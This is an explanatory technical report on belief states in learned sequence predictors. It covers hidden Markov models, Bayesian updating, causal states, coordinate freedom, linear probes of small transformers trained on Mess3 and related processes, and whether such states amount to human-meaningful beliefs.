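# Belief states in learned sequence predictors, and why they need not be human-meaningful beliefs

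## Belief states and beliefs: what the terms mean

A sequence predictor is a system trained to give probabilities for the next item, or token, in a sequence, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, but it may be a single letter or digit in the small artificial problems used in much of the research. During training, the system assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty. Large language models are first trained this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage, pre-training, in which a model is trained on billions or trillions of examples, and a later stage, post-training, in which developers refine it for particular uses.

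To predict well, a system has to retain information about what it has seen. It keeps this information in internal states, which are long lists of numbers that change with each token. In small networks trained on artificial data, these states often match the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the data source. Such a set of probabilities is called a "belief state". This definition leaves open whether the network believes things in the way a person believes that it is raining, which depends on several further facts.

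### Hidden states and the belief update

The definition starts from a model of how the data are generated, called a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the process reached it.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a process called Zero-One-Random, which cycles through three hidden states. It emits 0 in the first (the 0-state), 1 in the second (the 1-state), and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the third (the random state). An observer sees only a string such as 011010, with nothing to mark which bits were random.

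One matrix for each token records all of this. In the matrix for token *x*, written T⁽ˣ⁾, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process now in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The matrix for token 0 has two nonzero entries: 1 for the move from the 0-state to the 1-state, and ½ for the move from the random state to the 0-state. The matrix for token 1 also has two: 1 for the move from the 1-state to the random state, and ½ for the move from the random state to the 0-state.

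Now take an observer who knows these matrices but cannot see the current state. The best such an observer can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. That list of probabilities is the belief state. Write it as a row of numbers, η. When token *x* arrives, the observer multiplies η by the matrix for *x*, then divides by the total so that the entries again add up to one:

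η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. That sum is the probability the observer gave to *x* before seeing it. The formula applies Bayes' rule once per token.

In the Zero-One-Random process, the observer starts with probability ⅓ on each state, because in the long run the process spends a third of its time in each. If the first token is 1, either the process was in the 1-state (probability ⅓) and is now in the random state, or it was in the random state (⅓), flipped a 1 (½), and is now in the 0-state. The weights are ⅓ and ⅙, and dividing by their sum gives ⅔ on the random state and ⅓ on the 0-state. If the next token is 0, either the process was in the random state, flipped a 0, and is now in the 0-state, with weight ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, or it was in the 0-state and is now in the 1-state, also with weight ⅓. So after "10"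 the belief is half on the 0-state and half on the 1-state.

The string "01" leads to a different belief state. After the 0, the observer assigns probability ⅓ to the 0-state and ⅔ to the 1-state. The 0-state cannot emit a 1, so when the 1 arrives, the observer is certain that the process was in the 1-state and is now in the random state.

| Tokens seen | Belief: 0-state | Belief: 1-state | Belief: random state | Chance the next token is 0 | Chance the token after that is 0 |
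|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The most important rows are those for "10" and "01", which both give even odds on the next token, but for different reasons. After "01" the observer knows which state the process is in, and that state emits 0 or 1 at random. After "10" the process is in one of two states, each of which determines the next token, and the observer will not know which state it was until that token arrives. The token after next must be 0 after "01", but is 0 only a quarter of the time after "10". An observer who remembered only the odds on the next token could not distinguish these situations and would then predict badly.

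Shai and colleagues use this point to explain why a network trained only to predict the next token might keep track of more than the next token. A distinction that doesn't affect the current prediction can affect a later one, and a network that has discarded it will then predict less accurately.

Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a fixed list of options. For three hidden states, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, the centre for equal probabilities, and a point along an edge for a belief that rules one state out. The belief states of the Zero-One-Random process occupy just seven points: the centre, three points on the edges and the three corners. The observer reaches a corner after at most three tokens and from then on moves only between corners. In other processes, the observer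 never settles into certainty, and the belief states can form intricate patterns. The arrangement of points that a process produces in the simplex is called its belief geometry. Anyone who knows the process's matrices can compute this geometry in advance, so researchers have a specific pattern to look for inside a network.

### Looking inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind most leading general-purpose AI models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a series of additions. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back in. The paper uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers, which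 move information from one position in the sequence to another, alternate with MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

The residual stream may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. No single coordinate has to stand for anything in particular because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing what the model does. Nobody can therefore read the residual stream by inspecting its entries one at a time.

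The usual tool for reading the stream is a linear probe, a linear map that researchers fit after training to read a quantity of their choice from a network's internal activations. To look for belief states, Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through a trained transformer and recorded the residual-stream vector *a* at each position. They computed the correct belief state *b* for the same input from the HMM's matrices, then used ordinary linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector *c* that bring W*a* + *c* as close to *b* as possible. In their main experiment, the probe mapped 64 numbers to three and recovered the predicted geometry. The network is never given *b*, and fitting the probe does not change the network.

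A probe can succeed because the network computes with the probed quantity, or because that quantity happens to be recoverable from activations that the network uses for something else or does not use at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers use an intervention, which means they deliberately change an internal activation and see how the output changes. Suppose a transformer trained on the Zero-One-Random process has just read "01". The probe assigns nearly all its probability to the random state, and the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next token. A researcher then shifts the activation until the probe assigns nearly all its probability to the 0-state instead. If the network relies on the information the probe decodes, it should now give nearly all its probability to 0. If 0 and 1 remain equally probable, the probe has decoded information that the rest of the network does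 not use.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) make this test precise in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that changing the quantity it reads shifts the network's output the way the correct answer would shift. The test requires knowing the correct answer, which is one reason so much of the research uses artificial processes.

### Three claims that often run together

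Shai and colleagues quote a 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". The step from good prediction to understanding combines at least three separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that an internal state is sufficient for predicting the future. A state is sufficient if also seeing the tokens that led to it would not improve the prediction. Any vector with this property can be called a "predictive vector". The technical literature uses "belief state" both for these vectors and in the narrower sense explained above. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller, writing about planning when part of the situation is hidden, use "belief states" in the narrower sense, for "probability distributions over the underlying model states". Teoh,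 Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the term for any sufficient summary of the past. They trace their usage to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), who described a belief state in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* as "a sufficient statistic for the past history". This broader definition does not require the vector's entries to be probabilities or to represent anything one could name. The complete list of tokens seen so far meets it trivially, and so does any reversible scrambling of a belief state. Teoh and colleagues note that a transformer does not even have to meet it at each position, because attention lets the network look up earlier tokens.

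A stronger claim is that the state encodes probabilities over hidden states that someone has named. This requires a list of hidden states, which the data do not provide. The 2024 forum post "Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" distinguishes a process, meaning the probabilities of all the strings it can emit, from a presentation, meaning one HMM that produces those strings. Every process has infinitely many presentations.

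In the Zero-One-Random process, how certain an observer is about the hidden state depends on which description of the process we choose. Suppose we replace the random state with two states, one that always emits 0 and one that always emits 1, and the process picks between them by a coin flip when it leaves the original 1-state. The process still generates the same strings with the same probabilities. But an observer who has seen "01" is certain of the hidden state under the first description and split evenly between two states under the second. Both beliefs are correct, and they give the same predictions for all future tokens. Measuring how sure a network is about the hidden state therefore requires first choosing a description, usually the one the experimenter used to generate the data or the smallest one that gives the same string probabilities.

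The strongest claim is that the state is a belief in a statement a person would recognise. To believe something in the ordinary sense is roughly to take it to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is something a sentence expresses and can be true or false. Belief can also come in degrees, for which Chalmers (2025) uses the standard term "credence" in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A person with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today takes the chance of rain to be one in four.

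The technical notion of a belief state is closest to the ordinary notion of belief in the case of credence. Each entry in a belief state is the probability of some possibility, and if a person could state that possibility, the entry looks very much like a credence. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, a network with the right belief state after "01" assigns a probability of one to the plain English sentence "The next bit will be a coin flip." That sentence is available because the process's designers gave its states a simple meaning. An algorithm that fitted an HMM with thousands of states to English text might well produce a state with no description shorter than its row of transition probabilities. A network could track the probability of that state perfectly without that probability being a credence in any plain English sentence.

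A belief requires more than a meaningful possibility. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and that a system can represent a proposition as something it takes to be true, as a goal or as a supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on the view of belief as a stored representation, the representation must also be available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to reach a goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted, so how much of this to require of a machine is open to dispute.

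A fairly undemanding standard for belief is enough for most purposes. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature, whether or not it has a mind, and he extends propositional attitudes to map-like representations that do not have the form of sentences. In the same spirit, this report says that a network has a human-meaningful belief if there is a statement that a person could understand and the network treats that statement as true, or as likely to some degree. This requires neither consciousness nor an inner language.

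The following sections examine whether a state that suffices for prediction must also encode probabilities over named hidden states, and whether such probabilities must be beliefs that a person could recognise.

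## Mathematical arguments: what good prediction requires and what it leaves open

A system that predicts as well as possible must distinguish between some pasts, but it can treat others alike without predicting any worse. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved which pasts it must distinguish. Their result is the strongest mathematical reason to expect something like belief states inside a good predictor, but it leaves open how the predictor records these distinctions.

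### Which pasts a predictor must tell apart

Shalizi and Crutchfield sort all possible pasts into groups, putting two pasts in the same group if they give every possible future, of every length, the same probability. They call each group a "causal state", but by "causal" they mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another.

The groups can be built up in stages. In the Zero-One-Random process, an ideal observer has seven possible belief states. They form five groups when sorted by their predictions for the next token alone, because an observer who has seen nothing, "10" or "01" gives even odds. These three states give different odds on the token after next, so looking two tokens ahead separates all seven. Four of the seven are what Shalizi and Crutchfield call transient causal states, which an observer passes through while still working out where the process is in its cycle. Once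 the observer has worked that out, only the other three occur.

In this simple example, the three remaining causal states match the three hidden states, but predicting data typically takes a larger mechanism than generating it. Mess3, the process in Shai and colleagues' main experiment, has three hidden states and infinitely many causal states, because an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state and new strings keep producing new mixtures.

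Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past, and that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can split causal states but cannot merge them, except for pasts that have probability zero. The proof uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If a group contains pasts with different distributions over futures, the best forecast for the group is a mixture of those distributions, and the mixture has higher entropy than the distributions have on average.

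Suppose a predictor of the Zero-One-Random process has the same internal state after "10" as after "01", and a 0 arrives next. After "010" the next token is certain to be 0, and after "100" it is certain to be 1. The two strings are equally common, so the predictor can do no better than even odds and loses one bit relative to an ideal observer, which would know the next token. If a 1 arrives instead, the loss is about 0.31 bits. The average loss is about 0.66 bits, all of it one step after the predictor failed to distinguish "10" from "01".

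Among groupings that predict equally well, the causal states require the least memory, which Shalizi and Crutchfield measure by the entropy of the states. For the Zero-One-Random process, once the observer knows which state the process is in, the required memory is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Any grouping that predicts as well and needs no more memory is the same grouping with different labels.

The theorem does not specify how a predictor labels the causal states. A predictor that stored three arbitrary code words, one per state, would satisfy it just as well as one that stored probabilities.

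The theorem also concerns ideal prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the probabilities of all strings are known exactly and do not drift over time, and that the predictor has to forecast futures of every length. A predictor that needs only the next few tokens can merge some causal states without predicting them any worse. A predictor that is very good but not ideal can merge more, since ignoring a distinction that rarely matters adds little to its average error. The assumption of ideal prediction is a serious limitation for natural text, because two different passages of English hardly ever have exactly the same probabilities for every continuation, so the exact causal states of English would group almost nothing together. A real network has to drop distinctions, and the theorem does not determine which ones.

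### Transformers can look back

Training rewards a network for predicting the next token, whereas causal states concern the whole future. Even so, a recurrent network that always gives the right next-token probabilities must hold a predictive vector at every step. A recurrent network computes each new state vector only from the previous vector and the new token, so if two pasts lead to the same vector, the network will give the same predictions after any continuation they share. But pasts in different causal states have some continuation after which the correct next-token probabilities differ. If two such pasts led to the same vector, the network would be wrong about at least one of them after that continuation.

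A transformer does not have this constraint, because its attention layers can use information from earlier positions. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that a transformer that predicts the next token as well as possible must hold all the relevant information about the past somewhere in the layers of the residual stream at each position.

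*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a small counterexample to a simpler version of this idea, that the final vector at each position must be a predictive vector. The data consist of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a network can use the same final vector, (−1, 1), after A and after B. After C, the network reads the first letter again and uses (1, −1) for AC and (1, 1) for BC. Its predictions are perfect, even though its final vector after the first letter carries no information about how the sequence will end.

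This is consistent with the hypothesis of Shai and colleagues, because the lowest layer at the first position still contains the embedding of A or B. A slightly longer example shows that the hypothesis does not hold in general. Suppose the sequences are ACCA and BCCB. At the second position, the network only has to predict another C, which requires no information about the first letter. At the third position, it can attend directly to the first. No layer at the second position therefore has to distinguish A from B. The hypothesis may still describe what training usually produces, but good prediction alone does not guarantee it.

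A network trained to predict further ahead need not learn the full belief state either, if it predicts each future token separately. Hu and colleagues show this with the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next two letters match and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A network can therefore predict the correct probabilities for each position while using the same vector for D and S.

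Recurrent networks must compress the past into a compact state. Teoh and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers have no built-in incentive to do so. Their method, Next-Latent Prediction, adds this incentive by training the transformer together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. If both this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, the final-layer vector must be a predictive vector. One can then read the next token's probabilities from it, choose a token, compute the following vector, and repeat to the end of the sequence without consulting the past again.

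Teoh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on turn-by-turn records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The ordinary transformer's top-ranked next turn was always legal. They then tested it on pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A model that tracked the city's map would continue both routes identically, but the ordinary transformer did so for only 65% of pairs. Next-Latent Prediction raised this to 71% and cut the effective number of dimensions in the final-layer vectors from about 160 to 53. Compactness alone does not ensure that a model treats equivalent pasts alike, since a transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead used 58 dimensions but continued only 64% of the pairs identically.

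These results are consistent with the theorem about causal states, because choosing a legal turn is a much lower standard than giving every turn its correct probability. They also show that a perfect score on a next-token test can be weak evidence about a model's internal state.

### The same predictions in other coordinates

Even if a network holds a predictive vector, the vector's entries need not be probabilities of hidden states, as a short algebraic argument shows.

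For an HMM with starting belief η, the probability of a string is a product of matrices:

Pr(x₁x₂…xₙ) = ηT₁T₂…Tₙ**1**

Here T₁ is the matrix for the first token, T₂ the matrix for the second, and so on, and **1** is again a column of ones. Now take any invertible matrix M whose rows each sum to one, so that M**1** = **1**. Replace the belief η by ηM, and replace every token matrix T by M⁻¹TM. The probability of the string becomes

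(ηM)(M⁻¹T₁M)(M⁻¹T₂M)…(M⁻¹TₙM)**1** = ηT₁T₂…TₙM**1** = ηT₁T₂…Tₙ**1**

Each M cancels with the M⁻¹ next to it, and the last M disappears because it leaves the column of ones unchanged, so every string keeps the same probability. The update after each token also works as before, except that every belief is multiplied by M.

For example, a process can have two hidden states, A and B. From A, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The matrix for 0 is [[½, 0], [0, 0]] and the matrix for 1 is [[0, ½], [1, 0]]. With M = [[2, −1], [0, 1]], the new matrices for 0 and 1 are [[½, −¼], [0, 0]] and [[1, −¼], [2, −1]]. An observer who is initially 80% confident in A has the belief (0.8, 0.2), which M transforms into (1.6, −0.6).

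| Tokens seen | Belief in A and B | Same state in the new coordinates | Chance the next token is 0, from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.8, 0.2) | (1.6, −0.6) | 0.4 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | ½ |
| 1 | (⅓, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅓) | ⅙ |

The values 1.6 and −0.6 clearly can't be probabilities. The last row is easier to misread because ⅔ and ⅓ look like an ordinary belief. Someone who read them that way would conclude that A is twice as likely as B, when B is actually twice as likely as A.

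The two sets of numbers in the middle columns of this table yield the same predictions, so the training data do not favor either one. A linear probe will succeed whichever set the network uses, because if the network uses the new coordinates, linear regression finds M⁻¹ and converts them back. A successful probe therefore shows that the belief is linearly recoverable from the activations. The researcher chose the coordinates by supplying the correct beliefs when fitting the probe.

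Even if we rule out negative probabilities by admitting only coordinates in which the matrices form a genuine HMM, some processes still allow many choices of coordinates. In Mess3, every entry of every token matrix is positive, so a small enough change of coordinates keeps them all positive. With the Mess3 parameters used in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), moving 5% of the first state's probability to the second state gives another valid HMM. It also has three hidden states and produces the same strings with the same probabilities. But an observer who begins with a belief of one third in each state under the original HMM begins with about 31.7%, 35% and 33.3% under the new one. The data cannot determine which of these beliefs is right, even if we require the smallest possible HMM.

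### States that are not probabilities of anything hidden

The matrices with negative entries above belong to a wider class of models called generalised HMMs. These models keep the matrix formula for the probability of a string and require every string's probability to be non-negative, but the entries of the matrices and the state vector can be negative. Riechers and colleagues sometimes call the state vector of such a model a belief state, but warn that it does "not always correspond to a probability distribution over latent variables", the unseen quantities behind the data.

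In the example with states A and B, an analyst could always change the coordinates back and recover a real belief. Some processes have a simple description in a few dimensions but no finite HMM, so there is no belief over finitely many hidden states to recover. In an HMM, each hidden state corresponds to a corner, and every state the observer can reach must be a mixture of the corners. The update after each token must also turn every corner into a mixture of corners. For these processes, no finite set of corners meets both conditions.

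Riechers and colleagues give two examples. Their Bloch Walk process emits four tokens, and its predictive vectors lie in a two-dimensional disc. A single quantum bit can generate it, but a classical HMM would need infinitely many hidden states. The Moon process has a three-dimensional generalised HMM, but no finite HMM or finite quantum system can generate it. These examples matter in practice, as a later section shows with networks trained on both processes.

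An HMM with infinitely many states can describe any process, for example by giving every possible past its own hidden state. A defender of hidden-state beliefs could therefore say that the network has beliefs about the states of such an HMM. In this example, those would be beliefs about which past has occurred, which don't help interpret a network that has just read that past.

Another kind of state, the predictive state representation, does not use hidden states. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced it in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001) for agents that act in a partly hidden environment. Each entry is the probability of a "test", the event that the agent makes certain observations if it takes certain actions. For a sequence predictor, which takes no actions, a test is a string of upcoming tokens. Littman and colleagues proved that when a finite model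 with hidden states describes the environment, the representation never needs more tests than the model has hidden states. The probability of any other test is then a fixed weighted sum of the entries.

For the Zero-One-Random process, two tests are enough, given that probabilities sum to one. Let *a* be the probability that the next token is 0, and let *c* be the probability that the next two tokens are both 0. Two zeros come next exactly when the process is in the random state and the coin flip gives 0, so the probability of the random state is 2*c*. The probability of the 0-state is *a* − *c*, and the probability of the 1-state is 1 − *a* − *c*. A predictor can therefore store *a* and *c*, update them after each token, and predict as well as possible without storing a probability for any hidden state.

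These entries are plausibly human-meaningful, because anyone can check a statement like "The next two tokens will be zeros" by waiting for the tokens. More generally, Riechers and colleagues point out that every predictive vector a real past can produce determines a probability for every possible future string. A good predictor may well have beliefs about future tokens, in the undemanding sense of belief adopted in the first section.

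People who want to read a language model's beliefs usually want to know what it takes to be true about the world the text describes. In the Zero-One-Random process, we could get from tokens to hidden states with one line of arithmetic because the HMM was known in advance, but nobody has the corresponding formula for ordinary text.

### The case for a canonical state

The limits on changing coordinates are the best mathematical reason to expect different networks to arrive at similar states. Shai and colleagues observe that every process has a natural description that does not depend on any particular HMM. Each past determines a probability for every possible future. These probabilities depend only on the data, and one can treat them together as a single point in a very large space.

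Often the points fill only a few dimensions of that space. To find those dimensions from a given HMM, one removes two kinds of direction. The first is any direction in which no past moves the state vector. In the four-state version of the Zero-One-Random process, for instance, an observer always gives equal probability to the two states that replaced the random state, so the belief has fewer independent parts than it appears to have. The second is any direction in which the vector could move without changing the probability of any future. The remaining coordinates are the smallest set of numbers that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. According to Riechers and colleagues, their geometry is unique up to a linear transformation.

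A linear transformation can stretch or shear the pattern of points, but it cannot bend it. If the point for one past lies halfway between the points for two others, it does so in every version, and the probability of any future after that past is halfway between its probabilities after the other two. This shared linear structure explains how a probe can find the belief geometry of the HMM that produced the training data, even though the network is never given that HMM, and why networks of different designs might agree.

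The canonical state supports the claim that a researcher who knows the process can recover its beliefs with a linear probe, but it does not determine the corners of the simplex. A triangle drawn around the points of Mess3 defines three hidden states, and a slightly different triangle does so equally well. A researcher who does not know the process would therefore have to choose the corners before using the geometry to make claims about particular hidden states.

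A network can predict perfectly without storing this geometry linearly. Shai and colleagues report an example that Rick Goldstein built at a research hackathon in 2024, using a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 distinct belief states. Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the process perfectly but did not represent the belief states linearly. When Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the same process in the usual way, a linear probe did recover the belief states from its layers taken together. The linear form must therefore come from something about training, because perfect prediction does not require it. Finding linear belief states after training is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read trained networks, but it is an empirical regularity,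 and experiments have to establish how far it extends.

### Can a theorem deliver human concepts?

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, aim at the stronger conclusion that the internal states of language models encode concepts people can understand. They suppose that a set of unseen variables, *z*₁ to *z*ₗ, lies behind every text. Each is a concept such as tense, sentiment or topic, and takes one of a limited number of values. Once these values are fixed, the text so far and the next token are independent of each other. Under three further conditions, they show that the model's final vector **f** for a text *x* is approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities:

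**f**(*x*) ≈ **A**[log p(*z*₁ | *x*); …; log p(*z*ₗ | *x*)] + **b**

The bracket stacks the log-probability of every value of every concept, given the text. **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** is a fixed vector. If we could undo the mixing by **A**, we could read off the probability the model assigns to each value of each concept.

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector for the text, **f**(*x*), with a vector that belongs to that token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. The argument's first condition is that the vocabulary contains enough tokens with sufficiently varied vectors to recover **f**(*x*) from these log-odds. The final vector is then a linear recoding of the model's own next-token log-odds, and this step doesn't involve concepts. If a model gives exactly the same next-token odds for two texts,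 its final vectors for them are therefore identical, however differently the texts are likely to continue. Any further information about later tokens has to be in earlier layers or at other positions.

Liu and colleagues introduce concepts as assumed variables. They also assume that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the values of these variables, and that changing the next token changes the concepts' probabilities only slightly. Under these assumptions, they can replace the next-token odds with log-probabilities of concepts.

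The human meaning of the variables comes from Liu and colleagues' definition, under which each value of a concept corresponds to a "distinct, human-interpretable semantic attribute", and not from this reasoning. Suppose there are just two concepts, tense (past or present) and number (singular or plural), and we replace number with a contrived variable called "match", which is "yes" for past singular and present plural sentences and "no" for the rest. Tense and match together carry the same information as tense and number, so if all three conditions held for the old pair, they hold for the new one. The theorem then implies that the final vector is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of tense and match, just as it does for tense and number.

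Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Undoing the mixture has no unique solution, because many different sets of variables can produce the same vectors. They narrow the choice by preferring sparse solutions, in which only a few concept values are active in any one text. This assumption is reasonable, but it cannot separate number from match, since each sentence has exactly two active values under either description. Liu and colleagues also warn that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice, and that some may capture "meaningless noise or non-semantic patterns".

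Their method recovers recognisable concepts. They built twelve versions and tested them on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, partly with pairs of texts that differ in a single known concept. These tests are evidence that the models encode some human concepts in a recoverable form, but people chose which concepts to look for.

The theorem also requires that the text leave almost no uncertainty. Tense usually meets this condition, because a sentence tends to make it obvious. An observer of Mess3, however, is nearly sure of the hidden state after some strings but quite unsure after others. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the belief geometry found in small transformers, where the activations are linear in the probabilities themselves and not in their logarithms. But the degrees of belief that people most want to read from a model often concern questions that the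 text leaves open. If a detective story has given the reader equal reason to suspect the butler and the gardener, the theorem gives no reason to expect a readable probability of one half for each.

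## Experiments with small transformers trained on known hidden processes

A network can predict well without holding belief states in a form that a linear probe can read, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces that form. Shai and colleagues were the first to answer this question for transformers. They posted their main result on a forum in 2024, before the full paper, and readers there raised several objections that affect how the result should be interpreted.

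### Mess3 and its fractal

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, and a different token is most likely in each state. In the version Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's most likely token with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

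An observer starts with a belief of one third in each state. If the first token is A, the belief in the A-state rises to 0.85, and a second A raises it to about 0.97. If a B follows the first A instead, the beliefs are about 0.36 in the A-state, 0.59 in the B-state and 0.05 in the C-state.

The belief states form a fractal because of the update rule. Updating on an A maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle that reaches into the A-state's corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. Every belief after the first token therefore lies in one of three smaller triangles. Each contains a distorted copy of the whole pattern, each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on.

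Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a context window of ten tokens, so there were only 59,049 full-length strings to check. A linear probe fitted to the last layer of the residual stream reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which means each probability was typically off by no more than about two percentage points.

A linear map with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce whatever shape the researchers are looking for, so they also ran controls. In one, they shuffled the belief states among the input strings, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer matched the activations. The probe then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the average of all the belief states and the best guess when the activations are uninformative. In another control, they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the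 other 80%, and the error barely changed. They also fitted probes at several points during training, and found that the fractal sharpened gradually and the probe's error fell along with the network's prediction error.

### Was the fractal to be expected?

One forum reader suspected that the fractal was largely an artefact of how the post displayed the data, but said they would change their mind if a plain linear projection of the residual stream produced it. Shai confirmed that it did, and the reader withdrew the objection.

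In the discussion under the post by Shai and colleagues, another reader asked whether the result should have surprised anyone. The reader cited the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which holds, roughly, that a good controller must model the system it controls. The reader argued that a sufficient model for data from an HMM is a set of probabilities over the hidden states, and asked how else a network could predict well. Shai replied that the belief states differ from both the next-token probabilities that training rewards and the three-state machine that generates the data. They belong to the process of inferring the machine's state, which has a more complicated structure than the machine. A third reader pointed out that the theorem does not specify how activations should represent the model, and the objector agreed that the success of a linear probe was new.

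The objector was right that the fractal isn't a separate discovery from linear readability. Any system that tracks Mess3 by Bayes' rule will visit the fractal's points, and if its probabilities are linearly readable, a linear probe will recover them. The fractal is still a demanding visual check on the probe's accuracy. Linear readability is a real finding, since Goldstein's hand-built network predicts perfectly without it.

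A further comment exposed a more serious weakness in Mess3 as a test case. Its next-token probabilities are themselves a linear function of the belief state. With the numbers above,

Pr(next token is A) ≈ 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the A-state)

and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal at about two thirds of the size. A network that kept nothing except its probabilities for the next token could pass the Mess3 test, provided it kept them in linear form. The commenter suggested using a process with more hidden states than tokens, for which the two patterns would have different numbers of dimensions.

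### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Shai and colleagues' second process, Random-Random-XOR, distinguishes between the two possibilities. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, and Goldstein built a network for it by hand. The process has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two after the first bit (one for each value it can take), and two after the second (one for each value the third bit must take). Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so a network has to combine at least three to learn anything.

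Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token, as the beliefs after "10" and "01" do in the Zero-One-Random process.

For each pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the network's representations with the distance between the true beliefs. The two agreed closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). Distances between the correct next-token probabilities matched the network's much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The 0.95 is the more important result, because a network that kept only next-token probabilities could not distinguish beliefs that share them, and so could not have produced such a close fit. Once a probe recovers the beliefs accurately, the 0.31 mostly reflects how much the geometry of the beliefs differs from that of the next-token probabilities for this process.

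The probe succeeded only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the residual-stream vectors from all the layers. It failed on every layer taken alone, including the last. It failed on the last layer because that layer only has to supply next-token probabilities, and can drop the distinction between belief states that share them. No two belief states in Mess3 give the same next-token probabilities, so their geometry survives to the last layer.

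It is harder to explain why no earlier layer held the whole geometry. Shai and colleagues conclude that the belief state is spread across layers, which their hypothesis about transformers allows. But each component of a transformer reads the residual stream at one depth, so no component receives the joined vector that the probe received. The analyst assembled the complete belief state in this experiment by joining the layers. Joining them also gives the probe several times as many inputs, and the process has only 2,046 different strings of up to ten tokens, so overfitting is a greater worry here than with Mess3.

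### From belief states to belief updating

Shai and colleagues found belief states but said they had not tested whether the network contains a circuit that carries out Bayesian updates. When a forum reader asked whether altering the belief in the residual stream would change the network's predictions, they replied that they had not yet tried it. Other researchers later ran such tests on Mess3 networks.

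The processes in these experiments were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary can exceed 50,000 tokens. For a realistic board game, let alone natural language, the simplex of belief states would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold the belief state only in some compressed form. Nobody could compute the exact belief states to compare with that compressed form.

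They also left open how belief states relate to "features", the meaningful units that interpretability researchers look for in a network's activations. A belief state may involve several features, each of which may appear in many belief states. A reader asked how interpretable these simplexes would be in much larger models, imagining them to be as unwieldy as a cell's signalling networks. Shai replied that he was "still wrestling with it". Mess3 is easy to interpret because its designers gave each hidden state a simple description: one favours A, one B and one C.

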